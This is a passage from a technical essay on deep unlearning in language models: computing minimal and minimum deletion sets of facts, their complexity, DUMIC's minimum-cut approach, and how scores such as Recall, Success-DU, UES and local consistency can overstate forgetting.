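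Siblings help explain the deletion set's size. Suppose Wyatt has a brother, Reid, who is also Camila's son. Under the printed rules, the target follows from "Wyatt's brother is Reid" and either "Reid's mother is Camila" or "Camila's child is Reid." The engineer can block this derivation by deleting either the link between the brothers or both facts that link Reid to Camila. If the model also contains "Reid's brother is Wyatt" and a rule for reversing that relation, either choice requires two deletions. Three such brothers would increase the smallest deletion set in the original six-fact example from three facts to at least nine.

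The counts of 6 to 17 are lower bounds, since more runs might find more sets. Any minimal deletion set has some chance of turning up. To see why, suppose the engineer deletes one of these sets. Every rule instance that yields a now-underivable fact must have at least one underivable premise, or the fact would still follow. If the algorithm happens to pick such a premise every time, it outputs exactly that set.

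However, the algorithm may be very unlikely to return some sets. Ten runs on the six-fact example with the added rule would miss {t, e, b, c} about 2% of the time. A target with five separate two-fact supports, none of whose facts the model can rederive, has 32 minimal sets, and finding all of them would take about 130 runs on average. Repeated runs are a reasonable way to get a varied sample, but the smallest set in the sample may not be the smallest possible, which is hard to find in general.

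If the sample lacks the set that an unlearning method came closest to completing, the method's score will be too low. This matters most for targets with many deletion sets, where a method has many ways to succeed.

### Rules with exceptions

Family rules are less reliable than they look. Under one of the printed rules, B is A's child if A is C's father and C is B's sister. This is false if B and C are half-siblings who share only a mother. Whether to include such a rule in R depends on the purpose of the deletion, as does the standard of support.

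Exceptions also undermine the proof, because a conclusion may then no longer follow once facts are added. Suppose the model has stored that Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, that Wyatt was born in 2001, and that Camila married Xavier in 2010. The dates give good reason to doubt the target, that Camila is Wyatt's mother. Deleting the wedding date removes that reason and makes the target easier to infer.

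A single pruning pass is no longer enough in such a case. The algorithm might leave out the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father and later restore the wedding date, after which the father fact would be safe to restore too. Testing one fact at a time doesn't prove minimality either, since restoring two facts together may be safe when restoring one of them alone isn't. Any definition that relies on a judge who weighs all the evidence, such as Wei and colleagues' definition, has the same problem. Such a judge can recognise the exceptions, but the engineer can no longer assume that a larger deletion is at least as safe as a smaller one.

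### Inferences that the rules cannot express

The rules have only triples as premises, so they can't use a negative answer. Suppose a reader knows that Wyatt's mother is either Camila or one of her two sisters. If the model correctly denies that it is either sister, the reader can conclude that it is Camila, although no triple in K supports the target. Unlearning can add to the evidence if it makes the model answer "unknown" for Camila while still denying the other two, because the difference suggests that she is the mother.

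Some inferences also depend on counting. Suppose a model has learned that Camila has two children, that Reid and Wyatt are the only children who have ever lived in her household, and that each is either hers or her sister's. If the sister has no children, Reid and Wyatt must be Camila's two children. A triple can record the number two, but no rule of this form can compare that number with the length of a list. An engineer could write a special rule for this family, but only if she thought of the inference in advance.

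Language models can combine facts in ways other than simple chains. *Leap-Of-Thought* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an early language model, to judge statements by combining facts in the prompt with knowledge it already held. The inferences involved included approximate counting and part-whole relations. The triple rules can express many of the part-whole inferences, but not the counting.

Other conclusions depend on many facts at once. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model on only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model then identified the unnamed city as Paris without writing out its reasoning or seeing examples in the prompt. Suppose a model holds 50 such distances and any three are enough to locate the city. A deletion set would have to include 48 of them, and finding it with these algorithms would require a rule instance for each of the 19,600 possible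 groups of three.

The evidence may be a pattern across training examples rather than a set of separate facts. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models could describe the behaviour that their fine-tuning was teaching them. In that case, there is no obvious triple to delete. Wu and colleagues leave richer kinds of fact and deduction to future work.

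## Why the cheapest deletion set is hard to compute, and when it is not

How hard it is to find the cheapest deletion set depends on how the supports overlap. No known algorithm finds it quickly for every knowledge base. But if the supports are exactly the paths between two entities, a computer can find it quickly, even when there are too many paths to list.

### One fact from every support

Every deletion set contains a fact from every support. Conversely, any set U that contains a fact from every support is a deletion set. If the target still followed from K \ U, we could remove facts from K \ U one at a time until no other fact could be removed without losing the target. The remaining facts would form a support that shares nothing with U, which contradicts the assumption that U contains a fact from every support.

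Deletion sets are therefore exactly the sets that contain at least one fact from every support, which mathematicians call hitting sets. In the six-fact Flores example, the supports under the original rules are {t}, {e}, {a, b} and {b, d}. Here t is the target, e names Wyatt's mother, b names his father, and a and d record the marriage from each side. The minimal hitting sets are {t, e, b} and {t, e, a, d}, the same two that the random algorithm found.

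### Checking, pruning and minimising

To check a proposed deletion set, the engineer removes it, computes the closure of the remaining facts and looks for the target. Among 100 people, a rule with three variables has at most a million instances. As long as the rules stay the same, the check takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of names. The check can become hard if the rules are allowed to grow. The premises of a single rule with 50 variables could require 50 people who all know one another, and finding such a group in a large network is a hard problem.

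Finding a minimal set also takes polynomial time, because pruning computes one closure per fact. Finding a minimum set, however, is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

Wu and colleagues say that their optimisation problem "can be NP-hard", citing a textbook but giving no proof. The problem is to find the minimal deletion set of which an unlearning method has deleted the largest share. If the method has deleted only the target, which every minimal set contains, that share is 1 divided by the size of the set, so the smallest set has the largest share. Finding a minimum deletion set is therefore a special case of their problem, and a proof that it is hard also proves that their problem is hard.

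### A proof with one rule

The proof needs only this rule:

(X, selected, S), (Y, selected, S) and (X, linked, Y) imply (S, exposes, S)

The relation names are arbitrary, but S could be an anonymous medical study that becomes identifiable once two of its participants are linked to each other.

Vertex cover is the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line between points. We can turn a network into a knowledge base by writing a fact (v, selected, s) for every point v and a fact (v, linked, w) for every line between v and w. The target is (s, exposes, s). Each line then gives one support for the target, consisting of the line's linked fact and the selected facts for its two ends.

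The selected facts of the points in a vertex cover form a deletion set of the same size. Conversely, we can replace each deleted link in any deletion set with the selected fact of one of its ends. This still breaks the link's support and doesn't enlarge the set, and the points whose selected facts are in the set then form a vertex cover. The smallest deletion set and the smallest vertex cover are therefore the same size, not counting the target, which must be deleted anyway if the model holds it. An algorithm that quickly found the smallest deletion set would also quickly find the smallest vertex cover. The rule is the same for every network, so the difficulty comes entirely from the facts.

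Suppose the study selected Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eli, and each is linked to the next, with Eli linked back to Ana. This ring has five supports. Each selected fact belongs to two supports and each link to only one, so two deletions break at most four supports. Three deletions can break all five, for example deleting the selected facts of Ana, Cleo and Dev.

Deleting the five links also works, and that set is minimal because restoring any one of them makes the target derivable again. The difference in size between a minimal set and a minimum set can be much larger than this. If one participant is linked to 100 others who have no links among themselves, deleting her selected fact is enough, but deleting the selected facts of the other 100 is also minimal.

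### Fewest deletions or least damage

Database researchers have studied a very similar problem for decades. A database computes views from stored tables, and a user may want to remove a row from a view. *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) distinguishes the aim of deleting as few stored rows as possible from the aim of losing as few other rows of the view as possible. In unlearning, the stored rows are the facts the model holds, and the view contains the conclusions that follow from them.

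Deleting the fewest rows and losing the fewest other results can require different deletions. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example in which deleting one stored row removes the unwanted result and a second result, whereas deleting two other rows removes only the unwanted result.

The aims also differ in difficulty. In an example that Buneman and colleagues take from earlier work, users can open any file held by a group they belong to. Suppose Maria can open the payroll file through 20 groups. To end her access, an administrator has to remove either Maria or the file from each group. This takes 20 deletions whichever one is removed from each group, so finding a smallest deletion set is trivial.

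Now suppose that nobody may lose any other access. If a colleague reads the payroll file through three of the groups, the file has to stay in at least one of them. If Maria reads the holiday calendar through three groups, she has to stay in at least one of those. Each group is a yes-or-no choice, and Buneman and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any combination of choices meets all such conditions. Approximation doesn't help, because when a harmless solution exists the minimum damage is zero, and an algorithm that kept the damage within some multiple of zero would have to find a harmless solution.

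The comparison with databases is imperfect because a conclusion disappears from a database view once its last support is deleted, whereas a language model may also store the conclusion as a separate fact. But if a user or the model has to work the conclusion out, deleting its last support does the same damage as in a database. An engineer who minimises the number of deleted facts ignores this damage.

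### Which rules make the problem hard

Freire and colleagues define a query's resilience as the smallest number of deletions that makes it false. Filling the target's names into a rule gives a query that is true when some facts satisfy the rule's premises. For Camila and Wyatt, the rule about husbands and fathers becomes the question of whether some Z is both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Several rules become a union of queries. *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (2026) notes that resilience for any such union is in NP, which means a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

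For queries that use each relation only once, Freire and colleagues determined exactly which are easy and which are hard. They first set aside any premise that never needs deleting because deleting another is always at least as good. The problem is then NP-complete if three of the remaining premises form a "triad", and solvable in polynomial time otherwise. In a triad, a chain of shared variables connects any two premises without using a variable of the third, as in "X treated Y, Y lives with Z, and Z employs X". They also extend the result to data with dependencies, such as each person having only one father, which can make a hard query easy.

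Repeating a relation can make even a simple query hard. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2019) states that the query R(x), S(x, y), R(y) is NP-complete, although it has only two variables and no triad. The rule about the anonymous study has this form once the study's name is filled in. If the rule instead required one person selected as a doctor and another selected as a patient, each relation would appear once. The premises would then form a row in which neighbours share a variable, and a network-flow algorithm would find the minimum deletion set.

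These results concern a single step from premises to conclusion, whereas in a deductive closure, conclusions can serve as premises for further steps. The hardness results also apply to deep unlearning, because one-step rules are a special case. The easy cases may not stay easy when other rules can rederive deleted premises.

### Exact answers and guaranteed approximations

An NP-hard problem can still be solvable in practice. The hitting-set problem translates directly into an integer program, a standard form for which fast commercial and free software exists. Let x_f be 1 if the engineer deletes fact f and 0 if she keeps it, and let w_f be the cost of deleting it:

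minimise Σ w_f x_f, subject to Σ x_f ≥ 1 over the facts f in each support, with every x_f equal to 0 or 1

Allowing the variables to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the linear relaxation, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Its minimum is never higher than the true minimum. In the ring of five participants, giving each selected fact the value 0.5 satisfies all five constraints at a total cost of 2.5. This is the lowest possible total, because adding up the five constraints counts each selected fact twice and each link once, so twice the total cost must be at least 5. The engineer can't delete half a fact, but this bound proves that two deletions are too few.

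In *A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming*, Makhija and Gatterbauer (2022) use one integer program for all queries of this type. They prove that the program and its relaxation have the same value in every case then known to be easy, so standard software solves these cases in polynomial time even if nobody has identified them as easy. In some of their experiments, the software was faster than an algorithm designed for the easy cases. *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?* (2024) gives a similar proof for one generalised form of the deletion problem.

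The program needs a list of supports, but there may be too many to write down, so the engineer can start with a short list and extend it. In the Flores example, suppose she starts with {t} and {e}. The program deletes t and e, but the closure still contains the target, and she finds that the support {a, b} is intact. She adds it to the list. If the program next deletes a along with t and e, she finds {b, d} and adds that too. With these four supports listed, the cheapest solution is {t, e, b}, and the target no longer follows. No deletion set that works can be cheaper, because it must include at least one member of every listed support.

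Raymond Reiter used hitting sets in 1987 to diagnose faulty machines. His counterpart of a support is a group of components that cannot all be working, given how the machine behaves. He searched for hitting sets with a tree that has one branch for each member of a group and extends each branch with a group it has not yet hit. In the Flores example, after t and e, the tree splits at {a, b}. The branch with b is finished because b also hits {b, d}, which the branch with a still has to hit. Searching the tree level by level finds a smallest set first, though the number of branches can grow exponentially.

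If exact methods take too long, one can use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly deletes the fact that breaks the most remaining supports per unit of cost. With n supports, the total cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the minimum. This factor grows like the logarithm of n and is about 7.5 for 1,000 supports. Buneman and colleagues explain that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm. However, their proof uses a query that gets longer as the data grows.

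When no support has more than m facts, solving the relaxation and deleting every fact whose value is at least 1/m gives a deletion set that costs at most m times the minimum. Each support contains a deleted fact, because otherwise its values would add up to less than 1. Makhija and Gatterbauer prove this bound for all the queries they consider. In the ring, m is 3, and the method deletes all five selected facts when three would be enough.

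If all facts have equal weight, an even simpler method needs neither the relaxation nor a full list of supports. It finds an intact support, deletes all its facts, and repeats until the target no longer follows. The supports it finds share no facts, so any deletion set needs a different fact from each, and the result is again at most m times the size of the smallest deletion set. In the ring, the method deletes six facts, which pruning then reduces to three.

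### When every path is a support

The problem is much easier when the supports are exactly the paths from the target's subject to its object. Each fact then acts like a pipe whose capacity is the cost of deleting it. The cheapest set of pipes that separates the subject from the object, called the minimum cut, has a total cost equal to the largest possible flow between them. Algorithms that compute this flow also find the cut, in polynomial time. Buneman and colleagues use this method for queries whose premises form a chain of different relations.

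Sibling facts come close to this ideal, because a sibling of a sibling is normally a sibling too. Suppose a model holds all 21 sibling links among the seven Weasley children and no facts about their parents, and count each link as one fact. To stop the model from deriving that Ron and Ginny are siblings, an engineer has to divide the seven into a group with Ron and a group with Ginny, and delete every link between the groups. Separating one child from the other six takes six deletions, two from five takes ten, and three from four takes 12. The smallest deletion set therefore removes all of Ron's sibling links or all of Ginny's. If the model holds each link as two facts, one in each direction, the engineer has to delete both, and the link's weight is the sum of their weights.

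A large number of paths does not by itself make the problem hard. Suppose ten diamonds stand in a row, and each has two routes from its left corner to its right corner, with two facts on each route. The row has 40 facts and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, but deleting one fact from each route of a single diamond breaks every path. An integer program that listed every support would have 1,024 constraints, whereas the flow algorithm works directly with the 40 facts.

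The cheapest deletion set can be hard to compute even when every support is a path. *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2024) studies queries that count only paths with certain sequences of relations. If checking the first relation, the last relation and each pair of neighbouring relations is enough to decide whether a sequence counts, a minimum cut in a suitable network gives the cheapest deletion set. But the problem is NP-hard when the only sequences that count are a–x–b and c–x–d. Paths of these two kinds can share a fact of type x, and a path that enters it through a and leaves through d doesn't count.

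In these queries a path may start and end anywhere, whereas a target fixes both ends. The problem is still hard with fixed ends, because one can add facts that are too expensive to delete, linking from the target's subject to every possible starting point and from every possible end point to the target's object. Adding these facts doesn't change the cheapest deletion set.

### How DUMIC chooses its cut

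DUMIC selects facts to delete using only paths that a judge has approved. Wang and colleagues define a successful cut as one that contains a fact from every approved path. Such a cut is a hitting set, and the smallest one may be hard to find. To select the facts, they instead merge the approved paths into one graph and compute the minimum cut between subject and object. This is easier to compute, but it can delete more facts than the smallest hitting set because it also breaks paths that exist only because approved paths meet at the same entity.

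Suppose the target is that Nora knows Pia, and the model holds four facts:

- a: Nora's husband is Omar (confidence 0.5)
- b: Omar's sister is Pia (0.9)
- c: Nora works in the same office as Omar (0.9)
- d: Omar works in the same office as Pia (0.5)

The judge approves the path a–b, which makes the women sisters-in-law, and the path c–d, which puts them in one office. It rejects the mixed paths a–d and c–b as too weak. With confidence as the price, these are the ways to break both approved paths with two deletions:

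| Facts deleted | Cost | Path left in the merged graph |
|---|---|---|
| a, d | 1.0 | c–b |
| a, c | 1.4 | none |
| b, d | 1.4 | none |
| b, c | 1.8 | a–d |

Hitting the two approved paths costs 1.0, but cutting the merged graph costs 1.4. (DUMIC's relation check returns one fact for each pair of people, so in practice the routes would run through further people, but the same thing can happen wherever approved paths meet.)

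The difference has no upper limit. Suppose 20 approved paths all use the same fact, so deleting it breaks them all. Ten of the paths each go from the subject through a different person before reaching the shared fact. The other ten use the shared fact first, then go through those same people to the object. The merged graph now contains ten shortcuts that skip the shared fact, each going from the subject to one of these people and straight on to the object. Cutting every path in the merged graph takes 11 deletions instead of one.

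The extra deletions may still be useful. After a and d are deleted, the model still contains the facts that Nora shares an office with Omar and that Pia is his sister, and many readers would guess from these that the women have met. Cutting the merged graph protects against a judge that wrongly rejects a path. An engineer who trusts the judge could instead solve the integer program for only the approved paths. With about 20 approved paths per target, as in the timing run on Qwen, the program would be tiny.

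Wang and colleagues define the cut for one target at a time, which can also make the total deletion weight higher than necessary when there are many targets. Suppose one target has the single path {a, x} and another has {b, x}, where a and b each have weight 0.5 and x has weight 0.9. Separate cuts delete a and b, for a total of 1.0, but deleting x alone would block both paths for a total of 0.9. A fact that is itself a target should have a weight of zero, because the engineer will delete it anyway.

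For the 100 targets in the study, the cuts added 136 supporting facts on Qwen and 132 on Gemma, out of 516 and 539 in the merged graphs. This is fewer than 1.5 per target on average, even though the targets were the facts with the most supporting paths in the reference graph. By comparison, separating Ron from Ginny takes five deletions besides the target, even without the facts about their parents. The targets may overlap heavily, so that one deletion serves several of them. The search may also have missed supports, which would make the cuts too small.

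### Confidence as a price

Using a model's confidence in a fact to measure the loss from deleting it has some merit. A model tends to be most confident about facts that appeared often in its training text, and these are often facts that many people ask about. Users lose less when a fact the model is unsure of is deleted, because they couldn't rely on its answer anyway.

In DUMIC, however, the weights vary only within a narrow range, because the entropy filter removes low-confidence facts before the cut is computed. With a limit of 1 bit, each fact weighs more than 0.5, so deleting two facts can never have a lower total weight than deleting one. With a limit of 0.5 bits, each fact weighs at least 0.89, so a larger cut can have a lower total weight than a smaller one only if the smaller one has nine facts or more. For most targets, a strict filter therefore makes the minimum-weight cut close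 to the cut with the fewest facts, and confidence mainly decides between cuts of the same size.

Breaking ties by the model's confidence can delete the more valuable fact. A model may be very sure of an athlete's shirt number and less sure of which hospital treats a rare disease, but the second fact matters far more to the people who need it.

Giving each fact a better weight still wouldn't account for the damage to other conclusions that makes Maria's case hard. A minimum cut adds up the weights of individual facts, but this damage isn't additive. If a model stores Camila's marriage as two facts, one about each spouse, deleting either fact alone changes nothing in the closure because the other restores it. Deleting both removes the marriage and everything that depends on it. Fixed weights can't represent this, because each fact would need a weight of zero while their sum would have to be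 positive.

An engineer can keep particular facts out of the deletion set by giving them infinite weight. In the general problem, Freire and colleagues found that forbidding deletions from a table can turn a query whose minimum deletion set is easy to compute into a hard one, or the reverse.

### Paths beyond the length limit

DUMIC's guarantee covers only the graph its search has collected, so a limit of two facts per path can leave a longer path intact, as in the earlier case of Bill and Charlie. With all five brothers, if every link has the same weight, there are 32 minimum-weight ways to break the five two-fact paths from Ron to Ginny, because the engineer can delete either Ron's link or Ginny's link for each brother. Most of these cuts leave a longer path intact.

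Only two of the 32 sets also block longer paths, the one that deletes all five of Ron's links and the one that deletes all five of Ginny's. When links are weighted by the model's confidence, the cut deletes the lower-confidence link for each brother, so it would pick one of these two sets only if those five links were all Ron's or all Ginny's.

With a limit of three facts, the merged graph also includes the links between the brothers. The minimum cut then blocks every chain that uses the collected links, even chains longer than the limit. This is an advantage over hitting only the approved paths. The graph still leaves out facts that appear only on longer paths.

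The engineer can reduce the remaining risk by removing the chosen set from all the facts the search has returned for any target, then checking whether the target still follows by a path of any length. If it does, she adds the intact support to her list and solves the problem again. Each check takes polynomial time when the rules are fixed, but it can't find a path that uses a fact the search never returned.

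## Testing whether the target can still be inferred

After choosing a deletion set, the engineer trains the model to unlearn the facts in it. The training rarely removes exactly those facts, because some survive and some that she meant to keep disappear. She then has to question the model again and check whether the target still follows from its answers. Researchers have proposed several scores for this, but most can indicate success while the target is still derivable.

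### Recall, Success-DU and Accuracy

Wu and colleagues compare what the model has lost with the target's minimal deletion sets. Let U be the facts in the knowledge base K that the model no longer gives correctly, and let M be a minimal deletion set. Recall is the largest share of any such set that the model has lost:

Recall = max over all M of |U ∩ M| / |M|

If the closest set has five facts and the model has lost four of them, Recall is 0.8, but the target still follows.

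When the list of minimal deletion sets is complete, Recall equals 1 exactly when the unlearning is deep. If Recall is 1, U contains a whole deletion set, and losing more facts can't make the target derivable again. Conversely, if the target no longer follows, U is a deletion set, so it contains a minimal one and Recall is 1. Any score below 1, whether 0.2 or 0.9, therefore means that the target is still derivable.

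Success-DU, which Wu and colleagues added in a November 2025 revision, reports this directly. It is 1 if the target lies outside the closure of K \ U and 0 otherwise, so its average over many targets is the share that the model has deeply unlearned. Accuracy measures what else the model has lost. If M* is the minimal set that gives the highest share in the Recall formula, then

Accuracy = |K \ (U ∪ M*)| / |K \ M*|

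which is the share of the facts outside M* that the model still gives.

In the six-fact Flores example, t is the target, e names Wyatt's mother, b names his father, c names Wyatt as Xavier's child, and a and d record the marriage from each spouse's side. Under the original rules, the minimal deletion sets are {t, e, b} and {t, e, a, d}.

| Facts lost | Recall | Success-DU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
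| t | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| t, e, a | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| t, e, b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t, e, a, d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t, e, b, c | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| all six | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging makes Recall harder to interpret. An average of 0.75 over 100 targets could mean that the model has deeply unlearned 75 of them and kept the other 25 intact, or that it has deeply unlearned none.

Accuracy has a different weakness. The model loses four facts in both the fourth and fifth rows, yet Accuracy is 1 in one and 0.67 in the other. Losing the marriage doesn't lower Accuracy because both of its facts belong to M*. A method could delete all ten facts in a set when deleting three would have been enough, and Accuracy would not fall.

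Recall also depends on the list of minimal sets, which Wu and colleagues obtain by sampling. With the extra rule about a husband's child, the minimal sets are {t, e, a, d} and {t, e, b, c}. If the sample contains only the first set and the model has lost exactly the facts in the second, Recall is 0.5 even though the unlearning is deep. Success-DU avoids this error because it requires computing only one closure and doesn't use the list.

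However, it is more sensitive to mistakes about which facts the model has lost. Suppose a model has lost exactly the ten facts of a minimal set, and the tester has a 95% chance of recognising each loss. If her errors are independent, she recognises all ten only 60% of the time. Otherwise, she wrongly concludes that the target still follows. The opposite error is more dangerous, because if she mistakes one retained fact for a lost one, she may declare success while a support is intact.

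### Scores for supporting paths

These three scores need rules and a full list of facts. Wang and colleagues instead score the supporting paths that they found in their Harry Potter graph before unlearning. As in their definition of deep unlearning, a path's confidence C(P) is the lowest confidence among its facts. Each path gets a score s(P):

- If the unlearned model answers any fact on the path wrongly or with "unknown", or gives the correct answer zero confidence, s(P) = 1.
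- Otherwise, s(P) = 1 − C_after(P) / C_before(P).

The Unlearning Effectiveness Score (UES) is the average of s(P) over each target's paths, averaged again over the targets. A path whose confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.25.

One open path is enough to rederive the target, but each path counts for less in the average when there are more paths. Ron and Ginny Weasley have 25 sibling paths of at most three facts. Suppose the model loses Ron's links to four of his five brothers, leaving only Charlie. This interrupts 20 paths, so UES is 0.8 if confidence in the remaining facts doesn't change. If the model also loses Ginny's links to the same four brothers, UES rises to 0.96, but the target still follows from the facts that Charlie is Ron's sibling and Ginny's sibling.

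The paths in UES exclude the target. A model that had lost every supporting path but still named Ginny as Ron's sister would score 1, so the tester has to check the target separately.

A high UES can also come from damage to the model. Wang and colleagues spread the correct answers in their multiple-choice questions evenly over A, B, C and D, so a broken model that always chose A would answer a quarter of them correctly. It would get both facts on a two-fact path right about one time in 16, and so would interrupt roughly 94% of such paths. Something similar may explain the runs on Gemma that reached a UES of 1.000 while the model's answers on neighbouring facts never agreed with the original's.

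UES turns negative when the model becomes more confident in the supports. A path whose confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the target's only other path is interrupted, that path scores 1 and the average is 0.25, the same as if each path had lost a quarter of its confidence. In one run, Wang and colleagues measured a UES of −0.643, so confidence on the surviving paths rose by at least 64% on average.

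Such a rise may not mean the model has learned anything. Wang and colleagues report one calibration temperature for each original model, but unlearning may change how a model's raw probabilities relate to its accuracy. Recalibrating the unlearned model on facts unrelated to the target would help distinguish a real gain in confidence from a change in how its probabilities are scaled.

### Counting what the neighbours lost

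To measure damage near the target, Wang and colleagues sample 30 facts within three links of its subject or object, leaving out the target and its supporting facts. Local consistency (Loc) is the share of these facts on which the model gives the same answer before and after unlearning. If 27 of the 30 answers stay the same, Loc is 0.9.

Loc measures whether a model gives the same answers after unlearning as before, regardless of whether they are correct. A model therefore gets full credit for repeating a wrong answer and loses credit for correcting it. Loc also stays the same if the model's confidence in an option falls from 95% to 40% but it still chooses that option.

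The sample leaves out all supporting facts, so the true facts in the deletion set don't count towards Loc. Deleting one supporting fact can give the same Loc as deleting twenty, provided that neither deletion damages the neighbours. Engineers therefore have to report the contents of the deletion set alongside Loc.

Thirty facts are also a small sample of what a model could lose. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* argues that a test of retained knowledge must cover far more facts than a test of forgetting, including facts that resemble the target in meaning, sentence structure or wording. Wang and colleagues add two general tests, the multi-subject exam MMLU and the 27 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. A model could lose many facts about minor characters without scoring lower on either test.

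### A judge that reads the retained facts

Wei and colleagues evaluate unlearning by comparing all the relevant facts that a model rates as true before and after unlearning. They choose 200 targets that the original model rates as true with high confidence. For each target, their YAGO3-10 search extracts a supporting subgraph of the facts on paths to the target's object that pass the entropy limit of 1 bit.

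After unlearning, the researchers extract the subgraph again from the changed model. This can pick up claims that the model didn't affirm before, which a fixed list of paths would miss. OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model acting as the judge, then rates how strongly each subgraph supports the target, from 0 for no support to 5 for near certainty. Its instructions group the entropies into levels of certainty so that it can give less certain facts less weight.

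If f(G) is the rating before unlearning and f(G′) the rating afterwards, the score for one target is

(f(G) − f(G′)) / f(G)

Wei and colleagues also call the average of this score UES, although it differs from the later score of the same name. For comparison, they compute a direct score by showing the judge only the target and the model's confidence in it. Suppose both ratings start at 5. If the model becomes very unsure of the target but keeps the supporting facts, the direct rating may fall to 1, for a score of 0.8, while the rating of the whole subgraph may fall only to 4, for a score of 0.2.

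One of their cases concerns an office complex in Toronto, Brookfield Place, and the firm B+H Architects:

| Fact | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| B+H Architects created Brookfield Place (the target) | 0.252 | 1.127 |
| B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties | 0.134 | 0.512 |
| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.110 | 0.441 |

Unlearning raised the target's entropy above the 1-bit limit, so it counts as forgotten in a direct test. The entropies of the two other facts also rose, but with three possible answers they still correspond to a probability of around 90% for "yes". The judge could infer from these two facts that the firm created the building.

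The case depends on loose standards for both supporting the target and forgetting it. An architect known for its connection with a property company need not have designed every building the company owns, so the support is suggestive at best. The model may also still know the target, because an entropy of 1.127 is compatible with a probability of up to 72% for "yes". At that probability, the model would still answer a direct question correctly. An engineer should check the chosen answer as well as the entropy before counting a target as forgotten.

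Wei and colleagues checked the judge on 50 targets, hiding parts of the subgraphs so that the support varied in strength. They compared the judge's average rating over three rounds with the average from three PhD students, and the two agreed closely in most cases. Where the judge gave the higher rating, the subgraph often had 50 to 100 facts, and the students had probably overlooked some paths. In other cases the judge missed a multi-step inference, as it did with Mooresville. The strong correlation shows that the judge and the students mostly rank the cases alike, but neither is a perfect standard for the other.

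### How much direct tests overstate forgetting

Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. They trained either all the weights or a small set of added ones (LoRA), and presented the targets as either sentences or questions, which gives 40 combinations. In 33 of them, the score for the whole subgraph was at least 20% lower than the direct score, and in 27 it was more than 30% lower.

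These percentages often make the gap look larger than it was, because many methods barely affected the targets. For example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 is a 74% drop. In absolute terms, the subgraph score was about 0.09 lower on average, on a scale where 1 means the target can't be inferred.

The gap matters most where the direct score is high enough to suggest that the unlearning worked. The direct score exceeded 0.5 in only 12 of the 40 combinations. In those 12, the subgraph score was 16% lower on average and 31% lower at most, but in ten of them the model also changed its answers on more than a fifth of the neighbouring facts. These models had lost much of the knowledge around the target, including many of the supports. Such damage didn't reliably close the gap, however. The model that changed its answers on the most neighbouring facts, about 85%, also had the largest absolute gap of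 the 40 combinations.

The share of supports that a model has lost is a poor guide to what someone can infer. In the same combination, the direct score was 0.959 and the model had lost about 76% of the original supporting facts, but the subgraph score was only 0.658. (Wei and colleagues call the surviving share "Recall". In their usage a low value is good, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' Recall.)

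Training for longer didn't close the gap between the two scores. The gap grew with each further pass over the targets when one of the models learned to forget from sentences while keeping most of its other abilities. An engineer who keeps training until the model passes the direct test may therefore get a more misleading result than if she had stopped earlier.

Unlearning from questions in the style of the test usually produced higher scores and more damage than unlearning from sentences. Wei and colleagues suggest that training on questions affects particular outputs, such as the word "yes", and may weaken the model's ability to follow instructions. In that case, part of the apparent forgetting is a change in how the model answers this kind of question. A tester can check for this by using a format that wasn't used in the unlearning.

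### Testing what the model answers

All these scores come from testing the premises. The tester finds out which facts the model retains, and then the tester, a set of rules or a judge reasons from them. In a behavioural test, the tester instead asks the model an indirect question and checks whether it reaches the forgotten fact or uses it to answer.

The two kinds of test can give different results. When asked, a model may name Xavier as Camila's husband and as Wyatt's father but still fail to name Camila's child, because that requires it to recall the marriage, use it to recall that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and apply the right rule. Unlearning may also have made "Wyatt" an unlikely answer to any question about Camila, even one the model could answer by reasoning.

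A privacy request calls for the premise test because a person can combine the premises without the model's help. The model's ability to reason matters more when combining them takes expertise that few people have, as it might with hazardous knowledge. Even then, a model that fails to infer the target in a behavioural test could infer it later if a user lets it reason for longer or breaks the problem into steps.

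How much remaining knowledge a behavioural test detects depends on its questions. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes to a question, such as using another name for an entity or requiring several steps of reasoning, can bring back supposedly forgotten information.

Qian and colleagues compare six kinds of multi-hop question, which draw on more than one fact:

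- following a chain of facts;
- applying a general rule to a particular case;
- carrying a property over to another name for the same thing;
- finding what several conditions have in common;
- ruling out all alternatives but one;
- reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

GPT-4o writes each question without naming the entity that links the facts. A second model breaks the question down to confirm that answering it requires the intended facts, and a further check rejects questions with more than one valid answer.

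They measure Forget Quality, which is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before it. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, Forget Quality is 75%. Forget Quality is negative if accuracy rises, which happened in several cases.

Their results cover three models and six unlearning methods. Forget Quality was lower on the multi-hop question than on the direct question in 62 of 108 comparisons. Indirect questions are thus often harder to defend against, but far from always. The kind of question a model is least protected against also varies with the method, so testing only one kind is not enough. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent reduced accuracy by 33.3% on elimination questions and by 72% on direct ones, while a method that disturbs the model's internal representations reduced it by 81.3% and 22%, respectively.

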